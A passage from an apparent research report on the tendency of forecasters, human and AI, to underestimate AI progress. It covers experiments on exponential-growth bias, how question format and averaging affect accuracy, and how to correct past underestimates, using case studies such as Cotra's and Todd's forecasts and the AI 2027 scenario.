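| Cases after 30 days, slow growth | 13,000 | 5,000 (65%) | 15,000 (41%) |
| Days to a million cases, fast growth | 30 | 30 (42%) | 30 (21%) |
| Days to a million cases, slow growth | 80 | 90 (54%) | 80 (28%) |

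For fast growth, the median answer was six doublings too low when students saw the growth rate and two doublings too low when they saw the doubling time. The pace ratio fell from 2.5 to 1.2. This small change in wording probably helped so much because it made the arithmetic easier. Thirty days contain ten doublings, and many people know that ten doublings multiply a number by about a thousand, but few can work out 1.26 to the power of 30 in their heads.

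Asking for a date worked even better. The time needed to reach a level depends on the number of doublings, so the answers stay small and easy to imagine. Asking about time also helped when the students judged a policy that slowed the disease from the fast rate to the slow one. The policy would prevent about 985,000 cases in 30 days, but the median estimate was 8,600 when the spread was described with growth rates and 82,000 when it was described with doubling times. When the students were asked how much time the policy would gain, the median answers were 60 and 50 days respectively, and the correct answer was 50. Experts might therefore judge a slowdown in AI spending better if they were asked how many months it would delay a given capability.

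The LEAP survey gives reason to be cautious about asking for dates. The experts' median date for METR's time horizon reaching eight hours was at least two years later than the growth in their own forecast for 2026 implied. The Swiss students knew the growth rate and only had to apply it, while the LEAP experts had to decide whether growth would continue. Asking for a date removes the difficult multiplication, but forecasters can still assume a slowdown that they can't justify.

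A logarithmic chart should help for much the same reason as doubling times, because it turns steady percentage growth into a straight line. But people may still flatten a steep line, as Harvey and Reimers found, so the chart may correct errors in calculating growth without correcting the tendency to damp trends. Ordinary charts don't seem to be enough. News media often plotted COVID-19 cases, as *Is my visualization better than yours?* reports, but both the public and government officials still tended to underestimate the growth.

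### Working through the steps

Forecasters can also do the compounding one step at a time. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* describes an experiment in which American participants learned the current number of COVID-19 cases and that it was doubling every three days. One group directly guessed the number 15 days ahead. The other first guessed the numbers for four earlier dates, three days apart. The second group's final estimates were 173% higher, or about one and a half doublings.

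That shows that the steps raised the forecasts, but not that they made them accurate. Five doublings would have multiplied cases by 32, but only if the virus kept spreading at the same rate for 15 days, which social distancing was meant to prevent.

For AI forecasts, the steps may help mainly by showing where a forecaster expects growth to slow. Suppose the forecaster starts from the 80% time horizon of 3.1 hours that METR published in May 2026 and doubles it every seven months. That gives 6.2 hours in December 2026, 12.4 in July 2027 and 24.8 in February 2028. A forecaster who finds 24.8 hours implausible has to pick the step where the doubling stops, and can then look for a reason it would stop there.

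### Warnings, teaching and base rates

The same researchers tried a three-sentence warning that people often assume a virus is growing steadily when its spread is speeding up. People who read it gave estimates of recent case numbers that curved upwards more, though still not enough. The warning also mentioned that cases were doubling every three days, which the comparison group wasn't told, so it's unclear whether the improvement came from that fact or from the rest of the warning.

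Teaching has had mixed results. Schonger and Sele cite two studies in which lessons on exponential growth partly reduced the bias and two in which they did almost nothing. *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures* reports success with a short educational message in Germany. Knowing about the bias is clearly not enough. Among the Swiss students who had to estimate case numbers, Schonger and Sele found that 83% of those given growth rates and 91% of those given doubling times thought most other participants had guessed too low. Most of them had guessed too low as well. (This finding comes from a second analysis of the same experiment, so it isn't an independent replication.)

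Professional forecasters can calculate compound growth in a spreadsheet, so training in compounding would probably help them little. They might gain more from training in base rates, which are the frequencies of similar events in the past. Such training tends to help on general questions, but it could make forecasts of AI worse if it teaches people to expect little change. In its standard instructions, Metaculus tells its own AI forecasting programs to "put extra weight on the status quo outcome". That is reasonable advice for the site's yes-or-no questions, since 67% of those in its spring 2026 contest resolved as "No". But no change is one of the least likely outcomes for a quantity that has been doubling every few months.

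The more useful base rate for a trend is how much it has usually moved over a period as long as the forecast. If a benchmark's record has risen by at least ten points in seven of the past eight six-month periods, a forecast of a four-point rise over the next six months needs a good explanation. Teaching forecasters to look up this figure might well reduce underestimation, though a new benchmark, as MATH was in 2021, has no such history.

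### Supplying information with the question

Organisers often give forecasters the latest value and some history. Forecasters clearly use these figures, even when the figures are wrong. In the AI Digest survey, a starting value that was too low may account for nearly half of the forecast error on Cybench, and one that was too high contributed to the overestimate that Epoch AI found on SWE-bench Verified. Giving forecasters an up-to-date baseline is probably the easiest correction, though the evidence for it comes from recalculating old forecasts, not from an experiment.

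Extra detail about how a series behaves seems to help much less. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) repeats experiments by Afrouzi and colleagues with language models as the forecasters. In the original experiments, telling people more about how a series evolves didn't change their forecasts. Giving language models this information made their forecasts more biased, in ways that resembled human mistakes. The series were artificial, and each value depended partly on the last, so the result may not apply to strong growth. But it is consistent with the older finding that seeing more past values doesn't improve people's extrapolations of exponential growth.

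A sensible question would give the latest eligible value, its measurement date and the recent doubling time, and leave out long descriptions. Organisers also need to update the figures while the question is open. If a quantity doubles every four months, an otherwise perfect forecast that treats a four-month-old figure as current will be half the correct value.

### Quantiles and smaller questions

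Asking forecasters for several quantiles of their distribution, as LEAP does, and not only the median makes errors much easier to diagnose. The AI Digest respondents' intervals showed that their revenue forecasts were overconfident as well as too low, while their medians alone would have shown only that the forecasts were too low.

Asking for quantiles doesn't necessarily change a forecaster's median, however. A forecaster who expects a score of 50% can give a wide or narrow range around it. Asking for a range helps only if thinking about the upper end leads the forecaster to reconsider the median. The AI contests didn't test this, because they didn't ask a comparable group for medians alone.

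There is better evidence that other changes in question format matter. In the AI Impacts surveys, asking for the chance of a milestone by a given year has tended to produce later dates than asking for the year itself. This is close to a controlled test on AI forecasts, but the milestone hasn't happened yet, so nobody can tell which format is more accurate.

Breaking a question into parts can reveal a missing factor, as with the length of training runs in Cotra's compute forecast. But if a forecaster is slightly too cautious about each part, the errors multiply, and the total can be further off than a direct guess.

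Chains of probabilities are especially likely to go wrong in this way. Suppose a forecaster divides a milestone into five steps and gives each an 80% chance. Multiplying them gives 33%, which is correct only if each 80% is the chance of a step given that the earlier ones have succeeded. If one cause, such as heavy investment, drives all five steps, success at the first makes the others much more likely, and the true chance could be close to 80%. There may also be a route to the milestone that skips some of the steps. The forecaster can compare the chain's result with a direct estimate and a trend line. A large disagreement usually means the chain or the trend is flawed, and it's worth finding out which.

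### Choosing, rewarding and debating

An organiser who wants fewer underestimates might recruit people who expect faster progress. Todd ranks several groups' forecasts for the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that what they predicted for six months ahead took six to 18 months to happen.

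The groups in this ranking answered different questions at different times, so the comparison isn't controlled. In the XPT, experts and superforecasters answered the same questions, and the experts were more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Good Judgment quotes LEAP results from February 2026 in which superforecasters were the most optimistic group about AI forecasting, with a median prediction that AI would beat their own benchmark by 2028. Several AI systems had matched that benchmark by July 2026. Choosing a group because it was more optimistic last time therefore relies on the next trend also being fast. Choosing people who follow the trend closely seems safer, though the evidence for that isn't controlled either.

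Structured debate has even weaker support. Superforecasters raised their AI forecasts during the XPT's debates, but some may have been reacting to the news about Minerva rather than to the arguments. The XPT had no group that saw the same news without debating, so the two effects can't be separated.

Debate can also do harm by making people's errors more alike. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) cites research showing that just seeing other people's predictions can make a crowd's combined forecast less accurate. Organisers can keep most of the benefit of debate by collecting a private forecast first and a revised one after the discussion. Comparing the two also shows what the discussion changed.

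Paying for accuracy gives people a reason to look up the current record and revise old forecasts, but it hasn't removed the bias. The Metaculus tournament that Open Philanthropy funded and the Hypermind contest both offered prizes, and forecasters still made large errors in each. Neither contest had an unpaid group answering the same questions, so payment may have helped somewhat. Paying only the top few places can also encourage extreme forecasts, because getting lucky with one may be a forecaster's best chance of winning.

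### What averaging can't remove

Averaging forecasts reduces errors that differ from person to person, because forecasts that are too high partly cancel those that are too low. It does not remove an error that all the forecasters share.

Suppose every forecaster tends to be 0.6 too low, in log-odds or any other unit, and individual judgements vary around that point with a standard deviation of 0.8. If the individual variation is independent, the typical error of an average of *n* forecasts is

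√(0.6² + 0.8² / *n*)

The typical error of the average forecast is 1.0 with one forecaster, 0.65 with ten, 0.605 with 100, and still 0.6 with a million. Ten forecasters are therefore enough to remove most of the error that averaging can remove. The median has the same problem, because the forecasts are centred on a point that is 0.6 too low.

A large crowd's average can also look very reliable despite a shared bias, because it is so stable. With 100 forecasters, chance would move the average by only about 0.08. But about 43% of the individual forecasters would be closer to the truth than the average, compared with only about 8% without the shared bias.

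Adding a different kind of forecast helps if its errors are different. The AI Digest survey did well on FrontierMath because some people's forecasts were too low and others' were too high. Averaging the medians of the survey's 421 participants with Pimpale and colleagues' mechanical extrapolations would have helped much less. Both were too high on SWE-bench Verified and too low on Cybench, so their average would have missed by about seven points on the first and 18 on the second. On RE-Bench, the outcome was 1.13, and the average would have been 0.92, much further off than the survey's own 1.1.

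The problem may be worse when the forecasters are AI models. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for typical members of a human crowd. If all forecasters are equally accurate and each pair of errors has correlation *r*, averaging *n* of them multiplies the varying part of the error by

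√(*r* + (1 − *r*) / *n*)

Consulting three models instead of one reduces the error by only 8% when their correlation is 0.77, compared with 32% for three people with a correlation of 0.2.

Some of that correlation is unavoidable. When something unlikely happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction, and models without access to recent news would all miss the same events. The three models are also old. But the result is still a good reason not to treat agreement between chatbots as confirmation of a forecast.

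### AI systems as forecasters

AI forecasting systems have improved greatly since then. Metaculus runs a regular contest, FutureEval, in which AI programs and ten professional forecasters answer the same questions. The published score compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what happened:

score = 100 × ln(AI team's probability / professionals' probability)

A score of zero means the teams did equally well. A team of the best AI programs averaged −20 in the second quarter of 2025, which means it typically gave the outcome 18% less probability than the professionals did. Its average was −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26 for the following season, a gap of about 0.3%, which is far too small to distinguish from luck.

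The same contests show that a bigger team isn't always better. In spring, the best program alone scored −4.5, and teams of two to ten programs scored around −2. In summer, a team of all 274 programs scored −12, because the weaker programs added more error than averaging removed.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* lists systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind among those that have likely matched superforecasters on that test. Cassi's system breaks questions into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines several models' answers. But the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would do on today's questions.

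Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that many of the questions can be answered from sports or climate databases, and that some models may be copying the market forecasts they see. Both objections are fair, though Good Judgment sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the answer. de Neufville, a human forecaster who doubted in 2025 that AI could compete, now thinks it is close. He also has an interest in the answer, because he works with an AI forecasting company.

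#### Recalibrating their answers

Computer forecasts are easy to adjust afterwards. The usual method fits two numbers, *a* and *b*, to a system's past forecasts and applies them to new ones:

adjusted log-odds = *a* + *b* × original log-odds

Changing *a* moves every forecast up or down, and a *b* below 1 pulls overconfident forecasts towards the middle. On yes-or-no questions from early 2025, this adjustment lowered AI programs' Brier scores by 0.016. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome. Always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25, so this was a small improvement. Makers of AI forecasting programs disagree about whether such adjustments help, according to Metaculus's survey of their advice.

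An adjustment fitted to questions on every subject could make forecasts of AI progress less accurate. The models in Spiro's study gave "Yes" answers 7 to 14 percentage points too much probability. Correcting this would lower a forecast of 50% to around 40%. But on a question such as whether a model will score 80% by December, "Yes" means faster progress. If the models already underestimate AI progress, the correction will make that error worse. An organiser would need to fit the adjustment to AI questions alone, and few of those have resolved.

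#### Do AI systems underestimate AI?

No published test seems to have measured whether AI systems forecast too little progress in AI, though several studies come close. FutureEval includes questions about AI, but its results by question type don't show how AI systems did on them.

In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked six models when particular scientific advances would become public, using advances that appeared after each model's training data ended. All six gave dates that were too late on average. The average error ranged from 4.9 months for Llama 3.3 to 35.9 months for GPT-4o, with GPT-5.4 at 9.5 months and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 12.6. In one case, GPT-5.4 predicted November 2029 for a result about opioid drugs that appeared in December 2025.

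Part of this seemingly strong evidence of underestimation comes from the choice of events, because the study included only advances that had happened by March 2026. Suppose an advance was equally likely to appear in any of the next 24 months. The correct median forecast would be month 12. If the study counted only advances from the first seven months, about the length of GPT-5.4's test period, their average date would fall in the middle of month four. An unbiased forecaster would then seem more than eight months too slow. Most of GPT-5.4's error could come from this effect. GPT-4o's error is harder to explain this way, since Llama 3.3 had a similar test period and was only five months late.

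When Wu and colleagues also let the models search for information from before the cutoff date, the forecasts improved but remained poor. This suggests that AI systems, like human forecasters, need more than a current baseline to forecast well.

Other researchers have asked language models about AI benchmarks. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) reports that models can tell which benchmarks will be harder but have difficulty predicting exact scores. *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (2026) found that models can say which of two named AI systems will do better on a benchmark 77% to 80% of the time. The models did less well with systems released after their training ended, although those systems were also harder to rank by other methods. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) studies a related question. Ranking systems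 or predicting experiments is different from forecasting how far a record will rise in a year, so these papers don't establish the direction of the bias.

AI systems may be too cautious in their forecasts, for two reasons. A model whose training data ended a year ago may treat year-old systems as the best available. For a quantity that doubles every four months, its baseline would be three doublings too low unless it searched for newer results. Models also learn from human writing, so they may inherit human errors. Spiro found that before ChatGPT's release, human forecasters were biased on much the same subjects as the three models, with a correlation of 0.87. This is weak evidence of inherited errors, because the correlation covers only five subject categories and the resemblance disappeared on later questions.

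On the other hand, AI systems can compound growth without difficulty, and Spiro's models were too ready to answer "Yes". An organiser could settle the question fairly easily by giving AI systems and a human panel the same numerical questions on the same day, then comparing the signed errors once the questions resolve. The test would have to be live, because a later model's training data might include the results. Spiro suspected this kind of leakage in 27% of the questions in his study. The Forecasting Research Institute planned to add quantile questions to ForecastBench in fall 2026, which could supply suitable data if some of them are about AI.

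### Comparing the methods

To check a forecast, a reader can restate it as a doubling time (or a yearly change in log-odds for a test score), as the date when the trend will reach a round number, and as a series of values at equal intervals. The forecaster should see all of these versions before confirming the number. If any of them makes the forecaster want to change it, the original wording was affecting the answer. For a combined forecast, the reader can also look at the forecasters' written reasons. If nearly everyone relied on the same baseline or expected the same slowdown, the number of forecasters is weak evidence that the result is reliable.

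The table ranks the methods by strength of evidence, strongest first. "Not controlled" means no comparable group answered the same questions without the method.

| Method | Effect found | Subject of the test | Type of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving doubling times instead of growth rates | Median error fell from six doublings to two | Disease growth | Randomised |
| Asking when a level will be reached | Median correct or nearly so, if people know the growth rate | Disease growth | Randomised |
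| Estimating intermediate steps | Final estimates 2.7 times as high, with accuracy not scored | COVID-19 cases | Experiment |
| Warning or teaching people about growth | Partial improvement in some studies, almost none in others | COVID-19 and other growth | Experiments |
| Describing how a series evolves | No change for people, more bias for language models | Neither AI nor strong growth | Experiments |
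| Combining forecasts | Median about one standard deviation more accurate in the XPT, but shared bias remains | AI and other subjects | Individuals and their median on the same questions |
| Recalibrating AI systems' answers | Brier score better by 0.016 | General questions | Same forecasts before and after |
| Correcting the starting value | Cybench error would have fallen from 20 points to about 11 | AI | Not controlled (recalculation) |
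| Choosing domain experts | More accurate than superforecasters on four AI questions, less so on climate technology | AI and climate technology | Not controlled (groups differed in other ways) |
| Structured debate | AI forecasts rose, possibly because of news | AI | Not controlled |
| Paying for accuracy | Large underestimates remained | AI | Not controlled |
| Asking for quantiles | Shows overconfidence, effect on the median unknown | AI | Not controlled |
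| Breaking a question into parts | Can reveal missing factors or multiply errors | AI | Not controlled |

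## Correcting for past underestimates without overshooting

When someone's forecasts have been too low, the most direct remedy is to raise the next one. This takes one line of arithmetic, and a company or government can do it to its forecasters' numbers without changing how they work. The hard part is deciding how much to add, because some past errors were one-off surprises and many forecasters have already raised their own numbers.

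### How much of the average to add

Suppose a forecaster has *n* resolved forecasts, each with a signed error in log-odds. If the errors came only from a constant habit, adding their average to the next forecast would remove it. But part of any average is chance, and in a short record chance may be most of it. Statisticians deal with this by *shrinkage*, which means adding only a fraction of the average:

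correction = average past error × *n* / (*n* + *s*²/*τ*²)

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the individual errors, and *τ* is the typical size of a lasting bias among forecasters of this kind. The formula assumes that lasting biases are as likely to be positive as negative, and that both biases and errors follow a bell curve.

Forecasters can't learn *τ* from their own record, so they have to estimate it from other forecasters' records or assume a value. The table uses an assumed value of 0.5 in log-odds, which is enough to turn a forecast of 50% into 62%.

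| Resolved forecasts | Share to add if errors vary by 0.5 | Share to add if errors vary by 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 33% |
| 4 | 80% | 50% |
| 10 | 91% | 71% |
| 20 | 95% | 83% |

These shares apply to independent errors. If one new model causes surprises on ten benchmarks, the forecaster learns little more than they would from a surprise on one.

### A test on the forecasts for 2025

The Hypermind crowd's errors for June 2022 were 1.94 on MATH and 0.44 on MMLU, an average of 1.19. Someone who took this average as the typical AI forecasting error could have added it to the AI Digest survey's medians for 2025.

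| Benchmark | Median forecast | Half the correction added | Full correction added | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 55% | 69% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 93% | 96% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld | 60% | 73% | 83% | 72.6% |
| Cybench | 62% | 75% | 84% | 82% |
| Mean absolute error (log-odds) | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.92 | |

The full correction improves only the Cybench forecast. It turns an almost perfect FrontierMath forecast into one that is 28 points too high, and it further raises the SWE-bench forecast, which was already too high. On OSWorld, it replaces an underestimate with a slightly larger overestimate. Adding half the correction makes the OSWorld forecast nearly exact and improves the Cybench one, but larger errors on the other two benchmarks cancel these gains.

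The four errors (−0.55, 0.03, 0.57 and 1.03) varied so much that, even with hindsight, shifting every forecast by the same amount could not have reduced the mean absolute error below 0.53. Their average is 0.27, with a standard error of 0.34, so the survey doesn't show that respondents shared a bias on benchmarks. Epoch AI's analyst likewise advised forecasters as a group not to change much in response to the SWE-bench overestimate, since their arguments had been broadly right and the shortfall might have been chance.

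The shrinkage formula would have made a smaller correction. With the two errors from 2022 and a *τ* of 0.5, it adds 0.37 and gives a mean absolute error of 0.53. Including Hypermind's other two benchmarks halves the average past error, to 0.58, but lowers the correction only to 0.31. Doubling *τ* to 1 while using just the two original errors has a larger effect, raising the correction to 0.76 and the mean absolute error to 0.62.

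Multiplying would have been much worse than adding. The pace ratios for 2022 were 3.9 on MATH and 1.8 on MMLU, with a geometric mean of about 2.6. Multiplying each forecast rise for 2025 by 2.6 gives four forecasts between 91% and more than 99%, all of them too high.

Corrections should work better when the forecasters and the benchmarks stay the same. In 2022, the Hypermind crowd forecast MATH and MMLU again for June 2023, and its average error was 0.56. Adding half of the previous year's average error to its forecasts would have reduced this to 0.32, while adding all of it would have increased it to 0.63. These figures come from only two benchmarks, which is a tiny sample.

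### Forecasters who scored themselves

After the 2022 miss, Jacob Steinhardt looked for what forecasters had left out. He listed specific ways MATH scores could improve over the next year, such as larger models and better prompting. As he recalls in *AI forecasting two years in*, he could easily imagine a total gain of 14 points, which would have brought the record to about 64%. He also considered the overall trend, and his final median of 73% was only slightly too high.

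He had expected only some of the improvements on the list to happen, but most of them did. He had also forgotten that newer models would train on more data. Making a list like this takes more work than adding a constant, but the forecaster can learn from it what to include next time.

#### Cotra's forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Ajeya Cotra came third among the 421 respondents to the AI Digest survey. In Planned Obsolescence, she judged that her 2025 forecasts were somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue. FrontierMath was the only benchmark she clearly underestimated, and OpenAI announced o3's result on it about a week after she answered the survey.

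Her revenue forecast for the three companies was $17 billion, and the outcome was about $30.5 billion. She had misread the question as asking for the whole year's revenue, which did come to about $17 billion. But she decided that the misreading didn't excuse the miss, because she must have reached her number by multiplying the survey's starting figure of about $4.5 billion. With the corrected baseline of $6.4 billion, the same growth gives $24 billion, which removes more than half of the miss on a log scale.

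Cotra forecast revenue of $110 billion for the end of 2026. She described this as roughly a fivefold increase, matching her best guess for 2025, but it is only 3.6 times the starting figure of $30.5 billion. A fivefold increase would have given about $150 billion. Her 2025 forecast had been 3.8 times its starting figure, so she didn't raise her forecast growth rate despite what she had learned.

The outcome may still be close to her forecast of $110 billion. Todd's September figure for Anthropic and Fortune's later figure for OpenAI add up to about $115 billion, not counting xAI. If her forecast proves about right, it will be partly because of what looks like an arithmetic error.

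Her benchmark forecasts for 2025 were too high, but her errors for 2026 were in the opposite direction. She expected a score of about 80% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and the record had already reached 94% by September. Her forecast for METR's 50% time horizon was also very probably too low. Lowering her 2026 benchmark forecasts to correct for 2025 would have made both errors larger.

In August, Cotra also reviewed ten tasks from the same set of forecasts. In January, she had estimated about an 80% chance that AI would be able to do each of five tasks by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for each of five harder ones. Planned Obsolescence (2026) gives their status on August 13.

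| Area | Task given 80% | Status | Task given 20% | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game play | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a festival-quality film of over ten minutes | Not done |
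| Game design | Make a simple two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text adventure | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Done "in spirit" |

Cotra concluded that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. A simple count of successes is weaker evidence of a speed-up. Her probabilities imply five successes by the end of December, or three by mid-August at an even pace. The table has two definite successes and two arguable ones. Her estimate therefore seems to be based on how close the other tasks looked to being achieved, and on mathematics, where progress was clearly ahead of her forecast.

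Some of the verdicts are also debatable. AI agents had resolved more than a dozen open mathematical questions, but several people told Cotra that the agents couldn't explain their work well enough to write the paper. She had two AI models, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol, do much of the scoring, and they disagreed about the birthday party.

Cotra didn't automatically raise her probabilities for more extreme events. She had chosen the ten tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. In January, she had given a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the end of the year, and other forecasters told her this seemed a bit high. In March, after METR's result for Opus 4.6, she again thought 10% was about right. Underestimating AI on software tasks is some evidence about automated research, but research also needs judgement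 and creativity, which those tasks hardly test.

#### Todd's two mistakes

Benjamin Todd scored five of his formal LEAP forecasts in October 2026. Three outcomes were within his ranges, and the other two were far above them. In March 2025, he had also given less formal figures for what AI would do by the end of 2026. By his count, about three were on track and three or four were too low.

Todd blames his underestimates on two mistakes. He often set his forecasts halfway between the older, slower trend and the faster one since 2024. He also didn't fully appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is comparable to a rise from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%.

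The second was a real mistake, and measuring scores in log-odds fixes it. But treating every doubling as the same size would be another mistake, because in log-odds, going from 10% to 20% is a rise of 0.81, while going from 40% to 80% is a rise of 1.79.

Averaging the trends is less clearly a mistake. Suppose the old doubling time was seven months and the new one is four. Over 18 months, a forecast that averages the two growth rates will be too low by a factor of about two if the new trend continues, and too high by the same factor if the old one returns. Todd says it was unclear in early 2025 which would happen, so averaging was a reasonable hedge. As more models fit the faster trend, he needed to give that trend more weight, which is different from adding a constant to correct for past pessimism.

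Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. There is little evidence to check this against yet, because his forecasts of METR's time horizon and AI revenue for the end of 2026 have not resolved.

### A scenario that was too fast, until the slope changed

*AI 2027* needed a correction in the other direction, toward slower progress. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published by AI Futures Project in February 2026, found that progress on quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion a year compared with a forecast of $18 billion, but company valuations, SWE-bench scores and the estimated speed-up of AI research were behind.

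The 65% depends on how the forecasters combined their results. Averaging by category gave 58% to 66%. Across the 15 individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median was 84%, but seven of those predictions were about computing power, which the forecasters didn't want to count so heavily. The result for METR's 80% time horizon was either 104% or 66%, depending on which of the forecasters' curves was used, because the one they originally published contained an error and they later produced another.

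To correct a forecast date, they divided the remaining time by the pace:

corrected time = forecast time / pace ratio

The scenario came out in April 2025 and showed AI automating all coding 21 months later, at the start of 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would take 32 months, until late 2027. A pace of 58% gives spring 2028, and 84% gives spring 2027, so the choice of average alone moves the date by about a year. The forecasters then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the date to mid-2028.

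A pace below 100% also doesn't necessarily mean that the scenario's writers were biased. The scenario described the path they thought most likely, and their median dates were later.

By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put the pace at 70% to 90%. Part of the rise may be because they had dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the slow SWE-bench result. Their largest error was overestimating how fast public concern about AI would rise, which the AI Digest respondents also did.

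The forecasters' expectations changed more than the grades did. Their predicted dates had moved later during 2025, but then moved earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months, mainly because METR's new data implied a shorter doubling time.

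In August, Eli Lifland was still adding time to the model's dates to allow for unknown problems. He was glad to have done the same with an earlier model, though he now added less. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given a 50% chance of one arriving before 2029.

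METR's assessment of Anthropic caused this last change. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, says that a score combining many tests rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards, which is 1.9 times as fast (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the extra speed by October 2026, which would put AI's contribution five months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*.

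If METR is right, the February correction was already out of date when the forecasters made it, because the faster pace had begun four months earlier and most of their evidence came from the slower period. But the new estimate covers only one company's models, and different assumptions about the difficulty of the tests give ratios of the new pace to the old from 1.1 to 2.9. At 1.1, there was hardly any speed-up, and the February correction still looks sensible.

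Ryan Greenblatt describes a similar reversal in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. He had expected progress in 2026 to be a bit slower than in 2025 but came to expect it to be considerably faster, partly because better software around the models seemed likely to make them much more useful on very large tasks.

### Predictions by company leaders

The heads of AI companies have mostly overestimated progress. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 well-known public predictions and had settled five by September. It graded three that company leaders made for 2025 as missed. Dario Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code, Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human, and Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce.

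The site deliberately collects the most attention-grabbing predictions, so it probably makes leaders look worse than a full record would. Its grades also don't measure the size of a miss, so a prediction that comes true one month late counts the same as one that never comes true. Some predictions are hard to grade at all, because it's hard to say, for example, when an agent has joined the workforce.

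By Todd's rule, what company leaders promise in six months takes six to 18 months. This at least gives the correction a size, since it implies a pace ratio between one-third and 1. Todd calls such promises only a little too optimistic, but an 18-month wait could be a serious problem for a planner who prepared for six. The rule also comes from short-range claims and may not apply to predictions several years ahead.

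Even a ratio doesn't help if a forecaster postpones the date by a year every year, because the expected wait never gets shorter. Musk's prediction for the end of 2025 failed, and *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* now lists his date as the end of 2026, but one postponement isn't enough to show a pattern.

Leaders' forecasts also differ too much for a single correction to suit them all. The same scorecard lists a much more cautious forecast from Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, who gave about a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2030. Anthropic has predicted powerful AI by early 2027, but Greenblatt put the chance of that at about 6% in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting*.

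### Learning, luck or selective reporting

These records contain some evidence of learning. Steinhardt found causes that earlier forecasts had missed, and his next forecasts were close. Todd found an error in how he read test scores, and anyone can verify the error. Cotra's benchmark forecasts went from too high to too low as progress sped up, which looks more like a change in the world than in her judgement.

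Luck could explain much of the rest. If a forecaster's errors vary as much as those in the AI Digest survey, they would need about 20 independent resolved forecasts to distinguish a lasting bias of 0.3 in log-odds from chance. None of these forecasters has published that many resolved benchmark forecasts.

Selective reporting is also a problem. Todd and Cotra deserve credit for publishing their misses, but Todd scored only five formal forecasts from a panel that answers new questions roughly every month. Many of the others haven't resolved, and forecasts that were too low are proven wrong sooner than those that were too high. People may also be more likely to write a review when events have surprised them.

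The annual State of AI Report, by contrast, grades all of its predictions. Of the 69 it made between 2018 and 2025, it counted 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. Grading every prediction prevents selective scoring, but these totals don't show whether the wrong predictions expected too much progress or too little. They also don't show whether the predictions were well calibrated, because that depends on the probability given to each one. A 48% success rate would be close to ideal for predictions given a 50% chance, but far too low for predictions given 90%.

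### When to correct, and by how much

A correction is most likely to help when the same forecasters have made several errors in the same direction on the same kind of question. Errors in benchmark forecasts shouldn't change a forecast of public opinion, and a crowd's errors shouldn't change the forecast of someone who already disagrees with the crowd. The past and current forecasts should also cover similar lengths of time, because most of an error can arise in a single year, as it did on the MATH benchmark.

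Before correcting a new forecast, a forecaster should recalculate their past errors with the correct starting values. With fewer than about five comparable errors, it's hard to justify adding more than half of their average to the new forecast. If some were overestimates and others underestimates, it's usually better to leave the median alone and widen the range. A forecaster with 20 or more independent past forecasts can justify adding most of the average.

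Past errors are a poor guide to future ones after a trend's slope changes, particularly if the forecaster has already adopted the new slope. Suppose a forecaster expected a quantity to double every seven months and it doubled every four. After a year, the forecast is 1.3 doublings too low. If the forecaster then switches to a four-month doubling time and also adds 1.3 doublings to correct for the earlier underestimate, the next forecast will be about 2.4 times too high even if the fast trend continues.

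After such a change, the correction should use only errors from forecasts made with the new slope. There will be few of these at first, so the shrinkage formula will make the correction small. The forecast itself, rather than the correction, should account for uncertainty about whether the change will last.

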